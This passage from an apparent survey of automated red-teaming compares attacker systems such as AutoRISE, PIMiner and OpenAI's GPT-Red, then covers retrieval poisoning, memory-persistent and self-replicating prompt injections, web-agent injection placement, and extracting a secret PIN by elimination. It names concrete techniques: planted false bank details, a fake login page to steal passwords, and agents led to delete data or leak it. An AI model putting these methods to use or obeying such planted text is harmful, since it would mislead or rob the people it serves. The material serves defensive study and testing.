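| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 14 | 82 |

AutoRedTeamer did best on Llama and Claude. AutoDAN-Turbo beat it on GPT-4o and tied with it on Mixtral, but needed 60,000 calls of preparation. The paper's headline figure of 46% lower cost matches the difference between AutoRedTeamer's 14 calls per request and PAIR's 26, and leaves out the 82 calls used to build AutoRedTeamer's library. Leaving them out is reasonable for a tester with many requests, who builds the library only once. The result on Claude is partly due to human work, because the human-written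 Pliny prompt was in the library from the start and reached half of AutoRedTeamer's success rate by itself.

Reading papers to find new attacks modestly improved AutoRedTeamer's results. Its attack success rate on Llama was 75% with only the four original attacks, 78% with only the eight it had added, and 82% with all twelve. Several of the eight were published techniques, such as rephrasing a request in the past tense, so the agent's main achievement was turning other people's research into working code without help.

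Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoRedTeamer by giving it only the names of 314 risk categories. Its attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a set of human-curated requests covering the same categories. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because AutoRedTeamer replaces requests that keep failing, while hard requests stay in the human-curated set.

PIMiner builds a library of strategies for prompt injection, where an attack has to suit both the user's request and the attacker's goal. The library starts with only a template for describing a strategy. Each strategy gets a text file that describes the strategy's general pattern, examples, the models and tasks it suits, and the conditions under which it fails.

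For each scenario, a router reads a summary of every file and passes up to three of the files to the attacker, or the blank template if none fits. The attacker makes up to ten attempts and can consult these files, condensed notes from other scenarios with the same target and the full history of the current scenario. When all the scenarios are finished, a fourth component, the digester, updates the library. It uses a successful attack to add an example to an existing strategy, widen the range of cases the strategy covers or create a new strategy. After repeated failures, it narrows that range.

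Wang and colleagues built the library with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker. They used 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from IPIArena, a benchmark from a public prompt-injection competition, against each of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With ten attempts per scenario, this required at most 1,600 runs of the target models. They then tested PIMiner on scenarios it had not seen, again with ten attempts each.

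| Target | Used to build the library? | ASR on IPIArena (21 scenarios) | ASR on AgentDojo (30 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The library works on new targets, since the two rows with the highest success rates are for models that PIMiner had never attacked. But it was of little use against Claude Opus 4.5, where the percentages represent one success on each benchmark.

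PIMiner also did far better than PAIR and TAP. On InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, it succeeded in every scenario against GPT-5-nano, while TAP succeeded in 8% and PAIR in 1%. Wang and colleagues took the TAP and PAIR figures from an earlier paper, so a stronger attacker model may explain part of the gap. Their ablation is better evidence that memory matters, because it held the attacker model constant. Adding the library and the notes from other scenarios raised the average ASR on four unseen targets by 19.8% for a Claude Haiku 4.5 attacker and by 17.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The library also helped other companies' models. When PAIR used Gemini 2.5 Flash to attack GPT-4o-mini, PIMiner's strategies raised its ASR from 14% to 52%.

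RedEvoAgent condenses its memory into a single document of advice, which Zhang and colleagues call an attack skill. The document records which of the seven tools work on a target and when to switch between them. After each round of practice, another model proposes a revision, and RedEvoAgent keeps the revision only if it does better on a separate validation set. The update process credits each success to the last tool used before it. Otherwise, a tool that the agent used often would appear in many successful records and seem more effective than it was.

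The skill raised the attack success rate against MiniMax-M2.5 in one setup from 77.5% to 93.2% and reduced the number of tool calls. But the best single tool, which disguises a request by reversing its characters, reached 91.8% without any agent, so the agent had mostly learned to use the right tool sooner. The agent had a larger lead over the best tool on another benchmark, where it achieved a harm score of 74.3 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with the tool's 67.9.

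An agent can learn bad lessons even if it keeps only the revisions that raise its validation score. In one experiment with 20 validation cases, the last revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the test score from 28.8 to 20.8. The new advice focused on two tools that happened to suit those 20 cases.

### Search over attack programs

A strategy library changes which strategies the attacker can use, but people still write the program that uses the library. AutoRISE lets the agent change that program as well. Its coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits one Python file that contains the prompt templates, the mix of techniques and the rules for choosing targets. The initial file has nine techniques, including role-play and encoding. A separate language model follows the file's templates to write the jailbreak prompts.

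In each cycle, the coding agent reads the previous results and forms a hypothesis about them. It edits the file, and a fixed test harness runs the new version for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. It also records in a notebook what it tried and learned, and reads the notebook before the next edit.

The agent can't edit the harness, so it can't raise its score by making the test easier. Three language models from different companies judge each response, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them agree that the response is harmful. The score for a cycle is

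*S* = 0.60 *r* + 0.10 *d* + 0.10 *n* + 0.10 *c* + 0.10 *t*

Here *r* is the success rate, and *d* is the average dissimilarity between prompts, which the harness measures by converting each prompt to a vector. The novelty term *n* is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the last three cycles. The term *c* is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and *t* is the share of targets with at least one. Success still counts most, since a gain of 10 percentage points in *r* makes up for a loss of 60 points in *d*.

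To test whether the freedom to rewrite the program matters, Gautam and colleagues limited what the agent could change. Three versions started from the same file and attacked GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles. The first could change only numbers, such as how often it used each technique. The second could also add techniques as written templates, which is roughly what a strategy library allows. The third could change anything in the file.

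| What the agent could edit | Highest ASR in any cycle | Average ASR in cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 55% | 46% |
| Numbers and written templates | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The agent with written templates almost matched the unrestricted agent's best cycle but couldn't sustain that rate. After a cycle or two, each new template's prompts began to resemble earlier ones. The unrestricted agent wrote code that combined techniques and chose among them according to the harm category. The comparison covers only one fairly weak target, so it doesn't show how much this freedom would help against a robust one.

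For the main results, Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE once against four moderately robust models and once against two harder ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They then sent the best 200 prompts from each run to eleven models. On the five models that neither run had attacked, the prompts from the run against the four moderately robust models succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best existing prompt collection.

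This average covers success rates from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. Success depended less on the target for prompts from the harder run, which worked more than 40% of the time on four of the five models but only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2. These tests replayed stored prompts on the new models after AutoRISE's search had finished, so they measure how well the attacks transfer and give little evidence of what AutoRISE could do if run directly against GPT-5.2.

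People also helped the coding agent by giving it a written brief with many ideas to try, including gradual escalation and impersonating an authority, and a warning that standard techniques barely work on the hardest models. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the initial techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent then turned to two other techniques, which produced 97% of the jailbreaks in that run. One taught the target model a letter-substitution code through examples, and the other put many harmless questions and answers before the harmful request.

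AgenticRed uses a form of evolutionary search to develop red-teaming programs. GPT-5 writes several candidates in each generation. AgenticRed tests them on a small set of harmful requests and adds the best one to an archive, which GPT-5 reads before writing the next generation. The resulting programs succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3 8B.

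AgenticRed's attack programs also transferred well to commercial models, reaching 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. AutoRISE reached only 8.5% on GPT-5.2, although it used different requests and judges. Much of the gap is likely because AgenticRed transfers the program, which can query the new target and adapt, while AutoRISE's benchmark transfers only the finished prompts.

AgenticRed depended heavily on the systems it started with. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two human-designed systems from the initial archive, AgenticRed stopped improving after the second generation. It also kept reusing familiar designs. Over ten generations against Llama 2, attack templates and genetic operators (recombining and mutating prompts) appeared ten times each, and a method for suppressing refusals appeared eight times. Yuan and colleagues attribute this repetition to the published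 red-teaming research in GPT-5's training data.

### Training the attacker

All these systems use attacker models without training them further. For GPT-Red, however, OpenAI further trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights over many attempts to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage for OpenAI's recent production models.

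GPT-Red's threat model lets it control only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, which keeps it close to what an outsider could do. It can't change a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, for example. Some scenarios also limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output. Attack goals include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. GPT-Red also trains on direct injections, in which it writes a single lower-ranked message, and on jailbreaks.

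#### A tool for querying the defender

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool called defender_model ("defender" is OpenAI's name for the target). GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the attack at the chosen place, runs the defender and returns the results, which can include comments from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, which takes fewer tokens than rewriting the whole attack.

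GPT-Red can also write scripts that test many versions of an attack at once. In one published transcript, the defender had to name the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red's script sent five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions produced the wrong brand every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red could therefore confirm that the attack was reliable before submitting a version.

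Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of feedback helps an attacker more than extra independent attempts. They compared two attackers that used the same internal model, which had neither refusal training nor GPT-Red's attack training. One made *N* separate attempts at each problem, and the other made *N* queries in sequence, seeing each result before trying again. To solve a problem, an attacker had to get a GPT-5-series defender to break an instruction from its system or developer message.

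Both attackers did better with more queries, but the sequential attacker had a higher ASR at the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. This is good evidence that reading the responses helps, because both attackers used the same model and query budget. Training improved results further. In a separate test on indirect injections, GPT-Red had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 with the same tool and number of queries.

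#### The self-play loop

In *self-play*, the attacker trains against defenders that are themselves in training. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training software picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually a tool call, and a goal for the attacker. It also gives GPT-Red the information that the threat model allows.
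3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits a final one. The software discards the trial runs.
4. The software checks that the attack and the scenario are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The software inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue from there.
6. It calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

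OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for causing a valid failure. In an indirect injection, a failure is valid if the attack respected the threat model and achieved its goal. To earn full reward, the defender has to resist the attack and complete the user's original task. If the defender only had to resist attacks, it could earn full reward by refusing to read email at all.

Jailbreaks need a different reward because some harmful answers are worse than others. A rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it. To keep the attacker from scoring too easily, filters reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a translation or similar change, as well as conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

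The zero reward in step 4 matters because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that is rewarded, including cheating. If GPT-Red could succeed by changing how the search tool works, training would push it towards attacks that no outsider could carry out. With a reward of zero, such an attack scores no better than a valid attack that fails. This safeguard works only as well as the validity checks, which combine ordinary code with language-model judges. Wallace and colleagues inspected the checks and report that they worked well, but give no error rate.

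#### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is *mode collapse*, the same problem that filled Perez and colleagues' questions with the word "invisible" in 2022. An attack that reliably beats the only defender earns the full reward every time, so the attacker gains little by finding another. Training the defender at the same time helps because the defender eventually learns to resist that attack. Attackers trained against unchanging defenders were more prone to collapse and did worse against defenders not used in their training.

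Using many defenders further reduces the benefit of relying on one favourite attack. If one defender resists fake system messages and another resists imitations of its own reasoning, the attacker does better by first finding out which weakness its target has. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many of them failed, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

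This shows that GPT-Red varies its attacks between targets, but not how much it varies them against the same target. Wallace and colleagues judged that by reading examples, which they found strongly diverse. Developers can also reward variety directly. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an attacker that aims for substantially different attacks, and reports that Google rewards Gemini 4's red-teaming system for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings.

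GPT-Red could also attack systems it had not trained on. In one test, it worked through ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, choosing which tasks to attack and applying what it learned from one to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office, and gave it a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red achieved all three assigned goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Few outsiders would have such a simulation, but the final attack worked on the real machine.

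### Choosing between the approaches

The four approaches differ most in what a tester has to pay before the first useful attack.

| Approach | Preparation | Access to the target | Reported cost | On a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a fixed model | None | Responses and a verdict, ideally also the target's reasoning | 26 model calls per request for PAIR, 762 for TAP | Starts from nothing |
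| Strategy library | Builds the library, with no training of weights | For PIMiner, every step during preparation, then only the final output and a verdict | 82 model calls beforehand for AutoRedTeamer, about $20 in target queries for PIMiner | Reuses its strategies |
| Search over programs | Dozens of cycles, with no training of weights | Responses, which judges score | $116 for both AutoRISE runs | Replays the saved prompts or runs the program again |
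| Trained attacker | Reinforcement learning | Responses, often with token probabilities | For GPT-Red, comparable to a production model's reinforcement learning | Searches again with the skills it has learned |

PIMiner's $20 cost excludes the Claude subscription that covers the attacker, the router and the digester. The three judges accounted for more than half of the spending in each AutoRISE run, so a test with a cheap automatic check, such as whether a planted file left the company, could cost less.

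The success rates also can't be used to rank these systems. AutoRedTeamer, AutoRISE and AgenticRed try to make chat models produce harmful text, whereas PIMiner and GPT-Red mostly try to hijack agents through outside content. A technique that works for one purpose may be useless for the other.

Training an attacker doesn't always require GPT-Red's budget. Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner with PISmith, which trains a separate attacker for each target. On AgentDojo, PISmith did better against GPT-4.1-nano (81% to 63%) and slightly better against GPT-4o-mini (78% to 73%), but worse against GPT-5-nano (38% to 53%). Methods like PISmith often need around 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5, and their attackers tend to transfer poorly. GPT-Red avoids much of this problem by training against many defenders, which only a large developer can afford.

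For a company that wants to test one assistant, a strategy library looks like the best value. It costs little, improves with use, and the company's developers can read the files to see what worked and why. GPT-Red's knowledge is in its weights, which are harder to read. But OpenAI uses the attacks to train its own models, so it wants many attacks that get harder as those models improve.

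## Poisoned documents and other planted content

*Retrieval poisoning* means planting content in a source the target searches so that the search returns it and it changes the target's answer or action. This is harder than getting an email in front of a company's assistant, which anyone who knows an employee's address can do. The company may store millions of texts, and the assistant reads only a few of them for each question, so the search must select the attacker's text as one of those few.

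### How a search ranks documents

Systems that look up documents before answering use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the usual design, which works as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder turns every text in the database into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
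2. When a question *Q* arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too.
3. The retriever gives each text *T*ᵢ a similarity score, *s*ᵢ = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*ᵢ)), where *f* and *g* are the two encoders. Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
4. The retriever picks the *k* texts with the highest scores, and the software puts them into the model's context along with the question.

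Suppose *k* is 5 and an employee asks the assistant which bank account the company should use to pay its cleaning firm. An attacker has planted a note about a change of bank. With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Text | Score | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier record, with the genuine account | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Latest invoice, with the genuine account | 0.83 | 2 | 2 |
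| Planted note, with the attacker's account | 0.81 | – | 3 |
| Guide to paying suppliers | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| Emails about a late payment | 0.74 | 4 | 5 |
| List of approved suppliers | 0.70 | 5 | 6 (left out) |

The note had to score more than 0.70 to reach the model and have any effect, and it displaced the list of approved suppliers. Even with a score of 0.81, it has to compete with two texts that give the genuine account. An attacker who planted three notes scoring 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 would leave room for only the supplier record and the invoice, so the model would read three false texts and two true ones.

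### Getting into the top five and changing the answer

A planted text therefore has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it in the top *k* (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues, who use these names, build each text from two parts, one for each condition.

A language model writes the part of the planted text that changes the answer, a false passage of about 30 words. One such passage states that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. The attacker tests the passage on their own model and generates another passage if the model doesn't give the false answer. Finding a passage that worked took fewer than three tries on average.

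How the attacker writes the other part depends on what they know. In both settings Zou and colleagues study, the attacker knows the question but can't read the database or query the target's model. They can't see the scores in the table above, so they don't know what score to beat. In the black-box setting they also know nothing about the retriever, so they put the question itself at the front of the passage, because no other text is more similar to it. In the white-box setting they have the retriever's parameters, perhaps because the product uses a public one, and can calculate which wording scores highest.

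The attacker also needs a place to plant content. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In a company, an employee could upload a file, as could an intruder with the kind of write access that CodeWall says its agent had to Lilli's database.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. When Google's PaLM 2 answered using the five texts retrieved for each question, the black-box attack produced the intended false answer to 97% of 100 factual questions. The success rate was 99% in a database of 5.2 million texts and 91% in one of 8.8 million.

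| What the attacker planted | Planted share of the five retrieved texts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string computed to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, containing the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

Copies of the question took all five places but almost never produced the attacker's answer. The computed strings never reached the model. The false passage alone did fairly well because it was already about the right subject. On the 5.2-million-text database, it succeeded every time, so adding the question made no difference there.

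The 97% is largely due to the number of planted texts. There were five, and on average they made up 4.8 of the five texts the model read, so it rarely read a true passage alongside the false ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises PoisonedRAG for this, arguing that it works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. By that rule, one note about the cleaning firm's bank would fail and three would succeed. The paper proposes an attack called CorruptRAG as a more practical alternative, and words some of its false claims so that they also affect related questions.

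PoisonedRAG's success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues tested PaLM 2, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and other models of that period, and current models may be better at noticing when their sources disagree. The retrieval half of the attack is probably less dated, because the model that writes the answer doesn't rank the documents. A system that still ranks documents by their similarity to the question will tend to favour a text that opens with that question.

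### False facts and planted instructions

The note about the change of bank is retrieval poisoning but not prompt injection, because it contains no instructions. A note that told the assistant to send the supplier file to an outside address would be both. A defence against one kind of note can miss the other.

Zou and colleagues argue that planted false facts are harder to detect than planted instructions, which detectors can recognise with few errors. That claim about detectors looks too optimistic now that Nasr and colleagues have got past several of them with adaptive attacks. But false facts are still stealthier, because a false account number contains nothing that a detector trained to find instructions could recognise. The instruction hierarchy doesn't help either, because it denies authority to commands in retrieved text and the note contains none. The assistant was only answering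 the employee's request for a fact from the company's documents.

Defences against false facts can miss planted instructions. An assistant could compare its sources and report when one contradicts the others. This might catch a single false document, but a planted instruction can work without support from other documents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes the company's automated attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. In one case that Gizmodo reported, the attacker agent planted a single email in a user's inbox. The browser agent came across it while drafting an out-of-office message and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

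Zou and colleagues also tried two general defences, paraphrasing and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability, but neither was sufficient. The filter's insufficiency isn't surprising, because a language model had written the false passages.

Limiting what the assistant can do helps against both kinds of poisoning when the harm comes from the assistant's own actions. OpenAI recommends designing agents on the assumption that someone will mislead them. Its example is a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. One customer might falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and another might slip in an instruction to pay. A cap on refunds limits the loss in both cases. Such limits wouldn't protect the employee who asks the assistant for the cleaning firm's account number and then makes the transfer personally.

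The evidence that planted instructions work on recent models is much stronger than the evidence for planted false facts. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm still got current models to follow planted instructions, while PoisonedRAG's rates for false facts come from models that companies have long since replaced. Planted instructions can also be elaborate. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red wrote a search result that began with realistic content and continued with a passage imitating the target's own reasoning. The passage cited a policy that didn't exist and used it to justify running a certain command. The target treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command, which sent out simulated user data.

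### Text that stays in memory

A poisoned document has to rank high enough to be retrieved for each new question. If an attacker can get the same text into the assistant's long-term memory, and the software adds those notes to every conversation, the model will receive the text whatever the user asks.

Rehberger's attack on Gemini in 2025 showed that a document could plant such a note. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, by researchers at the security firm Radware. It stole a user's private information and wrote entries into ChatGPT's long-term memory of the user, so the attack persisted. ZombieAgent sent the data directly from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's machine showed no sign of a breach. OpenAI had already added protections in response to ShadowLeak, an earlier Radware attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent.

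Each demonstration targeted one product at one time. They show that memory can carry an attack from one session to the next, but they don't give a success rate, and a later version of either product may resist the attack. An attack on memory may also have no visible effect in the session that plants it, so a test that resets the assistant after every attempt would record the attack as a failure.

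### How an agent chooses where to plant text

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) attacks web agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser for a user. Unlike GPT-Red, it chooses where to insert its attacks, by observing which content the target views.

MUZZLE first lets the target carry out an ordinary task, such as replying to open issues in a software repository, and records every page element the target uses. One of MUZZLE's agents then scores the elements from 0 to 1 as places to plant text. The score reflects how visible the element is to the target, what privileges an attacker would need to write there, and how much text fits before the site cuts it off. MUZZLE also has the target carry out the attacker's goal as if a user had asked for it, to learn which steps the attack must describe.

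Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-scoring place and runs the ordinary task again. From the record of this run, it takes the first request to the target's model that contains the placeholder. It then replaces the placeholder with each candidate attack in turn and sends the model only that request, so it does not have to repeat the whole browsing session for each candidate. If the model's next step departs from the user's task, MUZZLE plants that candidate for a full test.

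When a full test fails, a judge decides which half of the attack failed. If the planted text reached the model but the model ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text never reached the model or was cut off, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list. The judge is checking Zou and colleagues' two conditions, applied to web pages. Checking them separately saves effort because rewording the text doesn't help if the target never reads it.

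Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE in a closed simulation with a code repository, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. Comments and replies were the best places to plant content on the first three, because anyone with an ordinary account can write them and they appear where the target is already reading. New forum posts mostly failed because other posts soon buried them.

The most successful attack on the forum stole the user's password. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tended not to comply when text told them to reveal it, so MUZZLE presented a fake login page as a verification step that the target had to complete before finishing the user's task. With GPT-4o as the target's model, this worked in four of five runs. Some attacks also crossed from one site to another. In two of five runs, a reply to a classified ad led the target to log in to the company database and delete its table of orders.

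Targets differed in how often they completed an attacker's goal after adopting it. GPT-4o adopted the goal of deleting the user's forum account in all five runs but completed it in only one, often returning to the user's task halfway. GPT-4.1 adopted it in four runs and completed it in all four. The software around the model also affected the results. Agent-E splits the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so when an attack took over the browser component, the planner had no information about what that component was doing. An attack that gave a stranger access to the repository succeeded in four of five runs against Agent-E, compared with two of five against BrowserUse, where a single model does both jobs.

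Syros and colleagues report that MUZZLE found 44 distinct attacks, but 44 is also the total number of successful runs across all their configurations, so the four password thefts count as four attacks. In a comparison with WASP, an earlier benchmark with fixed attack templates and hand-picked insertion points, MUZZLE succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP in 20%. But the comparison used only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack.

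The targets were also easier to attack than today's agents. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, and had no dedicated defences against injection, so the success rates are a poor guide to how a current browser agent would fare. The advice about where to plant text is more likely to still apply, since it depends largely on how websites work and who can write on them. A company could run the same search on its own assistant, where it can record everything the model receives. An outsider would need a local copy of the target to run the search, but only a user account to plant the finished attack.

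### Searching for injections that are already there

A company's mailboxes and shared folders may already contain injections that somebody else planted, which do nothing until an employee's request leads the AI system to read them. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes an agent that looks for these injections. Unlike the attacker agents above, which write injections, it writes ordinary-looking user requests and watches what the target reads as a result.

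PI-Hunter first lists the target's tools and the outside sources each one reaches. For every risky source, it writes a request an employee might make, often one that asks the assistant to quote or closely summarise what it finds. An evaluator then checks the record of the run for signs of an injection, such as text that resembles an instruction, an unusual tool call or a departure from what the user wanted. PI-Hunter uses this feedback to rewrite its requests. For example, it might widen a date range or pose as a new employee who needs a lot of background.

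After finding an injection, PI-Hunter temporarily blocks it, for example by telling the target to ignore that text or by cutting off the source. This simple step guards against mode collapse, where the search keeps returning to the injections that are easiest to find.

He and colleagues hid injections in two simulated environments and measured the share that PI-Hunter found. The baseline was an agent that looked for injections without PI-Hunter's procedure. The table shows the results in AgentDojo for injections written with AgentVigil, the strongest attack method they tested.

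| Target's model | Compromised sources found (baseline → PI-Hunter) | Injected instructions found (baseline → PI-Hunter) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% → 83% | 44% → 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% → 67% | 57% → 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% → 68% | 50% → 57% |

The gain is large on Gemini and modest on the other two. Most of the benefit may come from tailoring requests to particular sources. In a separate test on a target that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, PI-Hunter found 48% of compromised sources when it started from requests written for each source, and 19% when it started from general ones. Results improved with more rounds of rewriting, but levelled off after eight to ten.

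PI-Hunter also found injections in targets with defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of compromised sources it found fell from 48% with no defence to 46% with Spotlighting, 42% with MELON and 30% with PIGuard. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the defences leave many injections in place. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because PI-Hunter may have missed injections that a defence had either hidden from its evaluator or made harmless.

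He and colleagues could calculate these percentages only because they knew how many injections they had hidden. A company that runs PI-Hunter on its own documents and finds three injections will not know how many it missed. They haven't tested PI-Hunter in live systems, and they leave repairs to the developer. PI-Hunter would also probably overlook the note about the cleaning firm's bank, because its evaluator looks for signs that text is meant to direct the assistant.

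### Injections that copy themselves

An injection can also instruct the assistant to pass it on. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes a 2024 demonstration in which researchers sent an email to an assistant that stored messages in a searchable database. When the assistant retrieved the email to answer a later question, hidden text in the email made GPT-4 or Gemini Pro reveal private data and copy the hidden text into its reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply in its own database, where a later search could retrieve it.

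On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found such attacks against much newer models, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to 27 June. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report from a Chinese trade news site that quotes the post at length, describes three cases:

- **Email.** A user asked an assistant to answer a message from a personal trainer's office and book a session. Hidden text in the message told it to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the hidden text.
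- **Files.** A user asked for a spreadsheet based on a set of data. The data contained a fake system warning, which led the model to delete reports and then copy the attack into a file.
- **Slack.** A chain of workplace messages led the model step by step away from the user's task. It ended up sending a colleague tokens of appreciation and reposting the message that had started the chain.

According to CBINEWS, a GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, against a target based on the same small model. The Slack attack, which worked against the more capable GPT-5.5, came from GPT-5.5 itself running in OpenAI's Codex software. Press headlines credited all of these attacks to GPT-Red. OpenAI had also explicitly given the attacker the goal of making the target repeat the injection on a channel that others could read. The experiments show that an attacker agent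 can achieve this goal when someone sets it, which is less surprising than if the agent had come up with the goal itself.

OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. Cross adds that the published examples show one agent copying an injection, but no chain of agents infecting one another. A company should be much more worried if such chains can form. Suppose each compromised assistant exposes *n* others to the injection, and each of those copies it with probability *p*. On average, the number of compromised assistants grows only if *np* is greater than 1. A reply to a single sender has an *n* of at most 1, so the email attack would die out unless the conversation drew in more people. A post in a busy Slack channel is more dangerous, but if *p* is 5%, more than twenty assistants would have to read each copy for the number to grow.

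OpenAI is trying to reduce *p*. It has added copying to the goals it gives GPT-Red so that future models will encounter such injections during training, which it expects will make them more resistant. A company can reduce *n* without waiting for a new model. Cross suggests requiring human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files, which would slow an injection's spread even if every assistant that read it complied.

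## Extracting hidden prompts and secrets

*Prompt extraction* means recovering instructions or secrets that the developer wanted the target to keep hidden. If an email can get an assistant to copy the email's text into a reply, a user may be able to get the same assistant to copy its system prompt. For the company assistant, the hidden information might include the folders it must not open, the amount above which a payment needs a second signature and, if a developer was careless, the password to the document store.

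### Repeating, inferring and reading

The most direct method is to get the model to repeat its hidden text. An attacker can ask for the text outright, ask for a translation, or have the model complete a document that opens the way system prompts usually do. An attacker can also collect the model's answers and infer the instructions or data behind them.

Attackers can sometimes read a prompt directly from software without using the model, so training the model to refuse doesn't prevent this kind of extraction. For example, Piebald AI recovered prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by decompiling its package. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked some of their own extractions against those prompts in *Just Ask*. In the Lilli case, CodeWall counted 95 prompt configurations in the exposed database.

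### Finding a PIN by elimination

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red partly on simulated tasks in which the target receives a higher-ranked message containing a secret, such as a PIN, and an instruction not to reveal the digits. In one published example, GPT-Red found the PIN, 3207, by an *n*-ary search, in which each answer narrows the remaining possibilities to one of *n* groups.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the target answers yes-or-no questions truthfully, each answer can halve the number that remain. For 3207, the search could begin like this:

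| Question | Answer | Values left |
|---|---|---|
| Is it below 5000? | Yes | 5,000 |
| Is it below 2500? | No | 2,500 |
| Is it below 3750? | Yes | 1,250 |
| Is it below 3125? | No | 625 |

Ten more questions are enough to finish. Fourteen yes-or-no questions can always identify one of 10,000 values, because their answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values, while thirteen can distinguish only 8,192. If each question has *n* possible answers, the number needed is log*ₙ* 10,000, rounded up, which is seven questions with four possible answers each or four questions with ten.

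A real target might refuse or answer wrongly. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, fourteen questions would produce the right PIN only 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 89% if the errors were independent, but would require 70 questions.

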